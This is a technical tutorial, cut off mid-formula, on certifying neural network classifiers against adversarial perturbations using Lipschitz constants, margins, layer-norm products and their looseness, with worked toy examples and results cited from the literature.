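# Certifying neural network robustness with Lipschitz constants

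## What a Lipschitz constant is and what a certificate must prove

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the function's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Researchers use it to produce robustness certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's decision at a given input stays the same under every change to that input up to a stated size.

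### A network and its scores

A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and outputs one score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest.

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its scores in layers. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) writes the first step of layer i as zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, where hᵢ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ is a vector of biases. The layer then applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to each entry of zᵢ. The last layer skips the activation, and its entries are the scores. Convolutional layers fit the same scheme because a convolution is also a linear map. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear, which means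 that the input space splits into regions and the network is a linear map plus a constant inside each one, with kinks along the borders.

A very small example network has one input x and two scores, A = ReLU(2x) and B = ReLU(x − 1). Its prediction depends on the sign of the score difference g(x) = A − B.

| Input | A | B | g = A − B | Slope of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
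| x between 0 and 1 | 2x | 0 | 2x | 2 |
| x above 1 | 2x | x − 1 | x + 1 | 1 |

At x = 3 the scores are 6 and 2, so the network predicts class A with a margin of 4. From there, the margin grows as x increases and shrinks as x decreases, reaching zero at x = 0 and staying zero below it. Any change smaller than 3 leaves A ahead, so the true robust radius at x = 3 is 3. For an image classifier with thousands of inputs, nobody can read the radius off a table like this one, so we need methods for bounding it.

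### Failing to find an attack, and proving there is none

The concern that motivates certification dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its predicted class. It found a barely visible one for every image tried on every network studied, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise did far less damage, so testing random changes reveals little about the worst one. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hard to read, still left 51 percent correctly classified.

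Robustness claims use a norm, which measures the length of a vector, to define a "small" change to an input. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The norm ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x in the chosen norm. The claim is that the class predicted at x keeps the highest score at every point of the ball, which means that its score minus each other class's score stays positive.

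One way to test the claim is to search the ball for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered input. If it finds none, the search may only have been weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the usual suite of attacks left the defended model with about 62 percent accuracy. A search adapted to the defence reduced this to 11 percent, on the same kind of model and with the same limit on the changes. Even when the researchers altered the classifier so that every input was certain to have an adversarial neighbour, the original evaluation found one only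 60 percent of the time.

Attacks can also be wrong. A bug in the first version of that evaluation produced perturbations ten times larger than the rules allowed. That error could be found and corrected because the size of a perturbation is easy to measure. If an attack finds no adversarial example, no comparable check can show whether it missed one.

A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove the claim instead. Following Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, let it answer true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim: whenever it answers true, the input really is robust. It is complete if it certifies every true claim. An attack search that answers true whenever it finds nothing is complete by this definition, as Szász and colleagues point out, because a robust input has no counterexample to find. It is not sound,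 and soundness is what a certificate needs. (Some writers use the second word differently. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample for every input that is not robust. An attack search that can miss one fails that test as well.)

Some verifiers are both sound and complete, so they always reach a definite yes or no eventually, but this can take a very long time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to compute a lower bound on each score difference over the ball and certify the input if all the bounds are positive. This takes less computation but leaves some robust inputs uncertified. Sidibomma and Samavi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call these cases false negatives and attribute them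 to loose approximations. Certificates from Lipschitz bounds are also sound in exact arithmetic but incomplete.

Even a sound certificate proves only that the prediction is stable. If the network misclassifies an image, a certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong label throughout the ball. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

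### The constant depends on the norms and on the region

For a function f on a region X, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value, or more exactly the supremum, of the ratio

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

over all pairs of distinct points x and y in X. The numerator uses a norm on outputs and the denominator a norm on inputs, and the two need not be of the same kind. If X is the whole input space, the constant is global. If X is one stated region, such as a ball around an input, it is local.

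Both choices matter even in the small network. The global constant of g is 2, because its steepest stretch has slope 2, but the local constant between x = 2 and x = 4 is 1. If the output is the pair (A, B) rather than the difference, then above x = 1 each unit step in x moves A by 2 and B by 1. That is a change of 3 in the 1-norm, √5 (about 2.24) in the Euclidean norm and 2 in the maximum norm. These are also the pair's global constants in the three norms, so a Lipschitz constant is hard to use unless its norms are stated.

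A global constant has to cover pairs of inputs that are far apart and regions of input space that may be irrelevant to the image at hand. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that upper bounds on the global constant can grow exponentially with a network's depth, while the gradients near a given input may be much smaller. A bound on the local constant over a ball is enough to exclude adversarial examples from that ball, though it supports no claim about points outside it.

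The Lipschitz constant of a linear map f(x) = Wx is the induced norm of the matrix W, which is the greatest length of Wx over all inputs x of length at most 1. When input and output lengths are both measured with the Euclidean norm, this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. W maps the unit ball to an ellipsoid, and the spectral norm is the length of the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis.

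When the map has a single output, W is one row of numbers a, and its induced norm is the dual norm of a, the largest value of a·v over all v of length at most 1. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) states that the dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm is therefore its own dual, and the 1-norm and the maximum norm are duals of each other. For example, if a score difference has gradient (3, −4), an attacker can move it by up to 5 when the input change has Euclidean length at most 1, by up to 3 + 4 = 7 when each of the two inputs can change by up to 1, and by up to 4 when the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most 1.

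### Slopes, the Jacobian and the kinks

The definition compares all pairs of points, but the Lipschitz constant can also be found from derivatives at single points. The Jacobian of f at x is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Over a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest induced norm of the Jacobian (strictly, the supremum). *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) states this for differentiable functions with one output, where the induced norm is the dual norm of the gradient.

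The ratio of output change to input distance between two points x and y can't exceed the largest Jacobian norm. The change in f from x to y is the sum of the small changes along the straight segment between them, and each small change is at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the step. The ratio can also get as close to the largest norm as desired. At a point where the Jacobian norm is close enough to its largest value, a very short step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most gives such a ratio.

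The region has to be convex so that the segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose the region has two pieces, the points between −1 and 0 and the points between 1 and 2. The only slopes of g there are 0 and 1. But g is 0 just to the left of x = 0 and about 2 just to the right of x = 1, and those points are about one unit apart, so the constant over this region is 2 because of the steep stretch in the gap. Certificates usually use balls or boxes, which are convex and so avoid this problem.

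ReLU networks raise another difficulty because they have no derivative at their kinks. A Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere (Rademacher's theorem), but a segment can lie entirely along a kink. For example, ReLU(x₁), as a function of two inputs, has no derivative anywhere on the line x₁ = 0. Clarke (1975), in *Generalized gradients and applications*, developed the tool that deals with this. Clarke's generalized Jacobian at a point is the set of all limits of ordinary Jacobians at differentiable points approaching it, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Where the function is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. For ReLU, it is {0} below zero, {1} above zero, and the interval from 0 to 1 at zero. For g, it is the interval from 0 to 2 at x = 0 and the interval from 1 to 2 at x = 1.

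Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved the equality for functions with kinks, several outputs and arbitrary norms, using Clarke's Jacobian in place of the ordinary one. They state it for any open region, but their proof follows the segment between two points, so it too needs the region to be convex. The kinks do not raise the maximum. A norm is a convex function, so it reaches its largest value over Clarke's set at an extreme point, and the extreme points are Jacobians from nearby smooth regions (*LipBaB*, 2021). In the example, neither kink adds a slope greater than 2.

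To compute the Jacobian of a whole network, one starts with the last weight matrix and works backward. For each earlier layer, one multiplies on the right by a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one, then by that layer's weights. At a ReLU's kink, where its input is zero, the diagonal entry may be anything from 0 to 1. Software uses a single value, and the result can be wrong. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0 and so returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. The error occurs because the two ReLUs have a kink at the same point. Jordan and Dimakis show that such coincidences occur only for a set of weights of measure zero, and that without them the chain rule gives exactly Clarke's set.

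### Why the bound has to come from above

At x = 3, the difference g is 4. If we can prove that the global Lipschitz constant of g is at most K, then g is at least 4 − Kr at distance r from 3, which is positive as long as r is less than 4/K. With K = 2, this proves that the prediction is stable for every change smaller than 2. A looser bound of K = 4 is also valid, but it proves stability only for changes smaller than 1.

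An underestimate of K can make the radius in the same formula too large. The slope is 1 at x = 3 and everywhere above x = 1, so sampling only there suggests K = 1, however many points are sampled. This gives a radius of 4, which implies that class A stays ahead down to x = −1, but the scores tie at x = 0. The samples missed the one stretch where g is steep, and this can't be detected from the samples alone.

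Using the average slope leads to the same false radius, even though the average takes every point of the ball into account. Over the interval from −1 to 7, the ball of radius 4 around the input, g has slope 0 for one unit of length, slope 2 for one unit and slope 1 for six, so the average is exactly 1. An attacker can choose the direction and distance of the perturbation, so the steep stretch can have its full effect on g's output however short it is. Latorre and colleagues accordingly say that lower bounds and heuristic estimates can give a general sense of a network's robustness but do not certify it.

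A large upper bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. Szegedy and colleagues made this point about the bounds they computed. When the bound is too large to certify robustness, the result is "unknown". A tighter bound may then prove robustness, but finding the exact constant is computationally hard in general, and even the exact constant can underestimate the true radius. For g, it certifies a radius of 2 when the true radius is 3, because the calculation uses a slope of 2 for the whole distance from x = 3 to the tie, while g is that steep only on the last third.

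## From a Lipschitz bound and a margin to a certified radius

With two classes, a single score difference decides the prediction, and a bound on how fast it changes gives a radius directly. A classifier for the ten digits has nine such differences, one between the leading class and each other class, and its Lipschitz bound is often for the whole vector of scores. That bound must first be converted into a bound on the differences, which usually makes the radius smaller than necessary.

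### The radius theorem

Let f(x) be the vector of scores at an input x, let i be the predicted class, and let m be the margin. Suppose L is a Lipschitz bound for f, with the Euclidean norm on both inputs and outputs. Then the network still predicts class i at x + δ for every change δ whose Euclidean length is less than

m / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the theorem in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. We can prove it briefly by tracking how the gap fᵢ − fⱼ changes with the input, for any rival class j.

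1. The score vector moves by u = f(x + δ) − f(x), and the length of u is at most L‖δ‖.
2. The gap changes by uᵢ − uⱼ. This is the dot product of u with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else, and whose length is √(1² + 1²) = √2. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖.
3. The gap starts at m or more, so it stays positive as long as √2 · L‖δ‖ is less than m. The same holds for every rival, so none of them can overtake class i.

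The factor √2 comes from the worst direction in which the score vector can move. If only the leading score changes, falling by t, the gap shrinks by t. If the leading score falls by t/√2 and the rival's rises by t/√2, the vector also moves a distance t, but the gap shrinks by √2 · t. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves the theorem geometrically. The score vectors at which i and j tie form a hyperplane, and its distance from f(x) is the gap divided by √2. While L‖δ‖ is smaller than the distance to the nearest such hyperplane, the scores can't reach a tie.

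For other norms, Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz, and the factor becomes the dual norm of the same vector of 1 and −1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the general radius m / (2^(1−1/p) · L) for the p-norm. The factor is 1 for the 1-norm, √2 for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the maximum norm. The paper uses the same p for inputs and outputs, but only the output norm affects the factor. The radius is measured in the norm that L uses for inputs.

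A margin alone is a poor measure of robustness, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10 and leaves the certified radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. A ResNet-56, an ordinary deep image classifier, has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the theorem requires a margin of only 0.34.

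### A constant for each pair of classes

In the small network, the score pair (A, B) has Euclidean Lipschitz constant √5, so the theorem certifies a radius of 4/(√2 · √5) ≈ 1.26 at x = 3, less than the radius of 2 from the difference g. This radius is smaller because the theorem must cover the case where A falls while B rises, which never happens in this network. The pair changes fastest above x = 1, where A and B rise and fall together, so B's change offsets half of A's in g.

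One alternative is to bound each score separately. If scores i and j have Lipschitz bounds Kᵢ and Kⱼ, a perturbation δ shrinks the gap between them by at most (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)‖δ‖. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses this bound as its basic certificate. The bound still assumes that one score falls as fast as it can while the other rises as fast as it can. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a design by Qian and Wegman that computes each score with a separate network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Certifying a radius of ε then requires a margin greater than 2ε, whereas a single network whose whole score vector has a constant of 1 needs a margin greater than only √2 · ε.

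The sharper form bounds each score difference directly. If Kᵢⱼ is a Lipschitz bound for fᵢ − fⱼ, class j's score cannot exceed class i's within a distance of (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / Kᵢⱼ of x. The certified radius is the smallest of these ratios over all other classes j. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) bases its guarantee on score differences. The table applies each form to the small network at x = 3, where the true robust radius is 3.

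| What the constant covers | Constant | Resulting bound on the slope of g | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score pair, maximum norm | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Score pair, Euclidean norm | √5 | √2 × √5 ≈ 3.16 | 1.26 |
| Score pair, 1-norm | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1.33 |
| Each score separately | 2 and 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1.33 |
| The difference g | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With exact constants, the difference form never gives a smaller radius than the others, and it can give a far larger one. Adding the same function to every score changes no prediction, because it cancels in every difference. But adding 100x to both A and B raises the Euclidean constant of the pair from √5 to about 144 and lowers the radius from the theorem from 1.26 to about 0.02, while the radius from g remains 2.

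The class with the second-highest score need not be the one that limits the certified radius. Suppose one class scores 4 below the predicted class, and the difference between their scores has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Another class scores 5 below, and its difference has a constant of 5. The first class cannot match the predicted class's score at any distance less than 4/2 = 2, but the second might at a distance of 5/5 = 1, so the certified radius is 1.

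The last layer's weights supply constants for all the differences at little cost. Let h(x) be the output of the network up to its last layer, with Lipschitz bound L_sub, and let wᵢ be the row of last-layer weights that produces score i. Then fᵢ − fⱼ equals (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h(x) plus a constant, so

Kᵢⱼ = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · L_sub

is a valid bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues give this as their second certificate and use it in their experiments. The expensive part, L_sub, is the same for every pair, and ten classes have only 45 pairs of rows to subtract.

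The sharper form can give a much larger radius when the rows are similar. For example, if two classes have the rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), the matrix of these rows has spectral norm √18 ≈ 4.24. Bounding the whole score vector and applying the factor √2 then limits the gap's rate of change to 6 · L_sub. The rows differ by (0, 2), which has length 2, so the sharper form limits the rate to 2 · L_sub and triples the radius. In general, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer, so the sharper form never gives a smaller radius than the theorem does with that norm times L_sub as the Lipschitz constant.

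However, this approach accounts only for cancellation in the last layer. In the small network, we can treat the two ReLUs as a hidden layer and add a last layer that copies their outputs. The rows of this last layer are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their difference has length √2 and the radius is again 1.26. Obtaining the constant 2 requires a method that analyses the ReLUs and the subtraction together.

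For a linear classifier, the certified radius cannot be improved. Hein and Andriushchenko show that the exact distance to the decision boundary is the smallest ratio, over all rivals, of the gap to the dual norm of wᵢ − wⱼ. If the gap is 10 and the weight difference is (3, −4), the exact radius is 10/5 = 2 in the Euclidean norm, 10/7 ≈ 1.43 in the maximum norm and 10/4 = 2.5 in the 1-norm.

### Local constants and the choice of the ball

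The same argument works with a local constant, with one restriction. Let K(r) be a Lipschitz bound for the score difference on the ball of radius r around x. It limits the difference only inside that ball, so it certifies a radius of at most

min(r, gap / K(r)).

Leaving out the first term can produce the same false radius of 4 that sampling gave at x = 3. The slope of g is 1 throughout the ball of radius 2, so the ratio is 4, but the correct certified radius is min(2, 4) = 2.

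The choice of radius for the ball therefore matters, because a small ball caps the certificate at its own radius, while a large one may include steeper parts of the function. At x = 3, any ball with radius greater than 2 includes points where the slope is 2, and the ratio falls to 4/2 = 2, so the best local certificate is no better than the global one. At x = 5, the gap is 6 and the global constant certifies a radius of 6/2 = 3. The ball of radius 4 covers the interval from 1 to 9, where the slope is still 1, so the local certificate is min(4, 6) = 4. The true radius there is 5.

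Hein and Andriushchenko find the best r by binary search. K(r) can only grow as the ball grows, so the ratio gap / K(r) can only shrink. If the ratio is at least r, the whole ball is safe and the search tries a larger one. Otherwise, it tries a smaller one. (They write that their bound on the constant decreases with r, but this must be a slip, since the bound increases.) With several rival classes, the search uses the smallest ratio. To certify one fixed radius ε, no search is needed. We set r = ε and check that every gap exceeds K(ε) · ε. For images, we can also exclude points of the ball with impossible pixel values when computing the constant, which may lower it further.

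Computing a local Lipschitz bound takes extra work but can certify a larger radius. Hein and Andriushchenko tested networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The certified radius from their global bound averaged between 13 and 69 percent of the radius from their local bound, depending on the data and the training method. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

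Measurements by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that much of this loss may come from loose bounds on the global constant, and less from the constant itself. In an ordinarily trained convolutional network, their global bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. Replacing the estimated global constant with estimated local ones enlarged the radius by a factor of only 1.13. The smallest adversarial change that an attack found was 1.82 times this local radius. The estimated constants are the largest gradients that a search found, so they may be too low, and the individual factors are rough. The product of the three factors, about 80, does not depend on those estimates and matches the ratio of the median adversarial change found, 0.97, to the median certified radius, 0.012.

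Local constants also take more computation, because each new input needs its own, while a global constant is computed only once. Leino and colleagues proved that if every point in a finite set can be certified with local constants, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on the set and can be certified at all of those points with a global constant. They construct it by making the score proportional to the distance from a boundary that runs halfway between points with different labels, so that the score is equally steep everywhere. This shows that such a classifier exists in principle, but not whether training can find a network like it.

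### Changing the norm

A Euclidean certificate also implies one in the maximum norm, but with a much smaller radius. If each of d pixels can change by up to s, the Euclidean length of the whole change can reach √d · s. A Euclidean radius r therefore guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only r/√d. Equivalently, converting the Lipschitz constant to the maximum norm multiplies it by √d.

An image of 28 × 28 pixels has d = 784, so the factor is 28. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network for large margins and certified a median Euclidean radius of 1.02, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the maximum norm this becomes 0.036, or about 9 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They note that Kolter and Wong used the same architecture but worked directly with the maximum norm, and certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94 percent of examples. The conversion reduces the radius more for colour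 images such as CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 input values. For these, a Euclidean radius of 36/255, a common test size, allows each value to change by only 0.65 of a step.

Part of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because being allowed to change every pixel a little gives an attacker more options. The rest depends on the gradient of the score difference. The exact constant for the maximum norm is the largest 1-norm of this gradient, while conversion gives √d times its largest Euclidean norm. For the gradient (3, −4), these are 7 and √2 · 5 ≈ 7.07, so conversion overestimates the constant only slightly. If the score difference depends on only one of 784 pixels, the gradient's two norms are equal and conversion makes the constant 28 times too large.

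A radius certified in the Euclidean norm also holds in the 1-norm, because the Euclidean length of a change never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries. The median radius of 1.02 also rules out single-pixel attacks on more than half of the test images, because one pixel can change by at most 1.

### From single radii to certified accuracy

The theorem does not use the correct label, so anyone can compute a certificate for an unlabelled image. Certified accuracy also depends on whether the prediction is correct, so measuring it requires a labelled test set.

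To measure certified accuracy, researchers fix a perturbation size ε and, for each test image, subtract the highest wrong-class score from the true-class score. The difference is negative if the network misclassifies the image. With the basic theorem, the image counts towards certified accuracy if the difference exceeds √2 · L · ε, so a single comparison checks both correctness and stability. With separate constants for the score differences, the score of the true class i must exceed that of every other class j by more than Kᵢⱼ · ε. Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows.

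Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that the network classifies both correctly and robustly. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since an attack may miss adversarial examples. Li and colleagues reported both measures for their own network and one of Qian and Wegman's. They used projected gradient descent as the attack, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the error and then returns to the ball of allowed perturbations.

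| Network | Test set and Euclidean radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Handwritten digits, 1.58 | 99% | 56% | 86% |
| Qian and Wegman | Handwritten digits, 1.58 | 99% | 42% | 87% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 72% | 58% | 64% |
| Qian and Wegman | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 79% | 44% | 72% |

For 30 percent of the digits, the network of Li and colleagues has neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy is between 58 and 64 percent for their network and between 44 and 72 percent for Qian and Wegman's, so these results don't show which is more robust. Qian and Wegman designed theirs to withstand attacks rather than to be certified, and because it uses a separate network for each score, it has to meet the stricter 2ε condition.

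## Multiplying layer norms, and why the product is loose

The simplest way to get a Lipschitz bound for a whole network is to find the constant of each layer and multiply them.

### The composition rule

Suppose a function f has Lipschitz constant L_f, and its output is the input of a function h with constant L_h. For any two inputs x and y,

‖h(f(x)) − h(f(y))‖ ≤ L_h · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_h · L_f · ‖x − y‖,

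so the composition has a constant of at most L_h · L_f. The only condition is that f and h use the same norm for the values that pass between them.

Luo and colleagues apply this rule layer by layer. A bias shifts both inputs equally and drops out of the difference. ReLU has a constant of 1, because its slope never exceeds 1. That leaves the weight matrices, and a network with matrices W₁, …, Wₙ has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most

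‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖,

where each norm is a spectral norm. Szegedy and colleagues already used this product bound in 2013, and Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it arguably the most popular bound for large networks.

Other activation functions can add their own factor to the product. Luo and colleagues list a constant of 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Leaving out the activations therefore doesn't change the bound for tanh, but it makes the bound looser than necessary for the sigmoid and invalid for GELU. Ten GELU layers multiply the bound by about 3.4.

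In the small network, the hidden layer has the weights (2, 1), and the difference g = A − B applies the weights (1, −1) to the layer's outputs. The product bound is √5 · √2 ≈ 3.16, while the true constant is 2. At x = 3, the certified radius is 4/3.16 ≈ 1.26, which matches the result from the radius theorem.

### Power iteration and its error

The product bound needs one spectral norm per layer. Classical algorithms take time proportional to m³ to compute this norm for an m × m matrix, which is slow for wide layers.

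Power iteration takes much less computation. It starts from a random vector v. Each pass multiplies v by W, then by the transpose Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. The two multiplications scale the component of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², the square of the i-th singular value. The component for the largest singular value soon dominates, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. According to Luo and colleagues, the error shrinks at least as fast as (σ₂/σ₁)ᵏ after k passes. Each pass takes about 2m² multiplications.

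The method doesn't need the matrix to be written out. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) notes that for a layer f(x) = Wx + b, the vector WᵀWv is the gradient at v of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖². Standard deep learning software can compute this gradient for a convolution without constructing W. There are also methods specific to convolutions.

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because no unit vector v can make Wv longer than that norm, and this is a problem for certification. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, and a starting vector with equal components along the two singular directions, the estimate is 1.58 at the start, 1.955 after one pass and 1.997 after two. The errors also multiply across layers, so in a network of fifty such layers, one pass per layer gives a product about a third of the correct one. The certified radius based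 on that product would be about three times too large.

An early estimate therefore needs a correction before it can serve as a bound. One can raise it slightly to a value c and check that c²I − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix. This is true exactly when the spectral norm is at most c, but the check takes cubic time again. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is a valid upper bound that takes very little computation, but it is much looser. For a small four-layer network that Scaman and Virmaux trained, the product of Frobenius norms was 648 and the product of spectral norms was 33.

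### Skip connections and attention

Many image classifiers contain residual blocks, which add their input x to the output of a branch φ to give x + φ(x). By the triangle inequality, a block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the branch's. This bound can also be loose. For example, if φ(x) = −x, the block always outputs zero, so its constant is 0, but the bound is 2. A chain of fifty blocks whose branches each have a constant of 1 gets a bound of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

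Luo and colleagues extend the rule to any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output, then adding up the products. Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm automates a similar calculation, following a program's computation graph from input to output. For a plain chain of layers, AutoLip returns the product bound.

The approach fails for dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between the tokens. Because the inputs enter both the weights and the values being averaged, the slope can grow without limit. Consider two tokens that are single numbers, a and t, with every weight matrix equal to 1. The first token's output is

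(e^(a²) · a + e^(at) · t) / (e^(a²) + e^(at)).

At a = 0, its derivative with respect to a is 1/2 + t²/4, which is about 2,500 when t = 100. This derivative grows without limit as t increases, and Luo and colleagues cite a general proof by Kim and colleagues. A local constant does exist over a ball of inputs. One bound that Luo and colleagues quote for it grows with the square of the inputs' size and roughly with the square of the number of tokens.

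### How large the gap is

Nobody knows the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network, so researchers compare the product bound with the largest Jacobian norm they can find, which is a lower bound on the constant. Khromov and Singh (2023) did this in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* for ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, using 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower bound. Even before training, the product was around 10²⁷.

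The gap is an upper limit on the looseness, because the network may be steeper at inputs nobody sampled. Khromov and Singh searched for such inputs in a smaller network, ResNet18. They took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and tested a million mixtures of them, and the norms rose by less than a factor of two. Steeper inputs near the photographs are unlikely to account for 40 orders of magnitude, but a global constant also covers inputs that look nothing like photographs.

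Shallow networks show a much smaller gap. For a classifier with only two inputs, Khromov and Singh sampled the whole input square at a million points. The largest slope they found was 144, compared with 136 at the training points alone. The product bound was 389, which is at most 2.7 times too large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of looseness ranging from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰.

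### Slopes that never occur together

The product bound is exact only if some input makes every layer stretch by its full norm, with each layer's output pointing in the direction the next layer stretches most. Kuang and colleagues show that a single square layer with generic weights and biases always reaches its full norm at some input, because one input can put every neuron at its steepest point. Looseness appears when another weight matrix follows, and they isolate several causes with very small constructions.

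The most extreme case is a dead neuron, one whose output never changes. Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, the input to the second ReLU is never positive, so z is always zero. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is 10⁶.

Dead neurons can be hard to recognize in a deep network. Kuang and colleagues describe a neuron with an output weight of a million that responds only while an earlier neuron's value lies in a certain interval. Whether the network ever has the resulting enormous slope depends on whether the earlier neuron can reach that interval, which can't be determined from the norms of the weight matrices.

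Biases have a similar effect because they determine where each neuron is steep. The function tanh(x) + tanh(x − 10) has a product bound of √2 · √2 = 2. One term is steep near x = 0 and the other near x = 10, so the slope never rises much above 1. If both biases were zero, the two steep regions would coincide and the Lipschitz constant would be exactly 2.

Kuang and colleagues make the discrepancy as large as they like by adding neurons. They connect d ReLUs to a single input with weights of 1, and give them output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Each weight vector has norm √d, so the product bound is d. If all the biases are equal, neighbouring neurons cancel and the function is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only half the neurons are active between x = −1 and x = 1, and the slope there has size d/2. With 100 neurons, the network's true constant can therefore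 be 0 or 50 depending on the biases, but the product bound is 100 in both cases.

With sine activations, the range is even wider. A sum of 2d sines with equal biases has a constant of 2d, equal to the product bound, but if the biases increase in steps of π, neighbouring sines cancel and the constant is 0. Any bound computed from the weights alone must hold for the worst possible biases. Kuang and colleagues point out that this applies to the semidefinite bounds too, which are otherwise tighter than the product.

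### Rescaling the neurons

Two sets of weights can give a ReLU network the same outputs but very different product bounds. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α doesn't change the network's output.

For example, rescaling the first neuron of the small network with α = 100 changes the hidden weights to (200, 1) and the output weights to (0.01, −1). The function g stays the same, but the product bound rises to about 200 and the certified radius at x = 3 falls from 1.26 to 0.02. The bound grows without limit as α increases.

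Rescaling can also improve the bound. With α = 1/√2, the hidden weights are (√2, 1) and the output weights are (√2, −1). Both vectors have length √3, so the product is 3 and the certified radius rises to 4/3 ≈ 1.33. No other rescaling does better. Rescaling never changes the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two vectors' lengths is at least the sum of the absolute values of these neuron products, which is 2 + 1 = 3.

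For a network with three weight matrices, the general form of the bound is

‖W₃D₂⁻¹‖ · ‖D₂W₂D₁⁻¹‖ · ‖D₁W₁‖,

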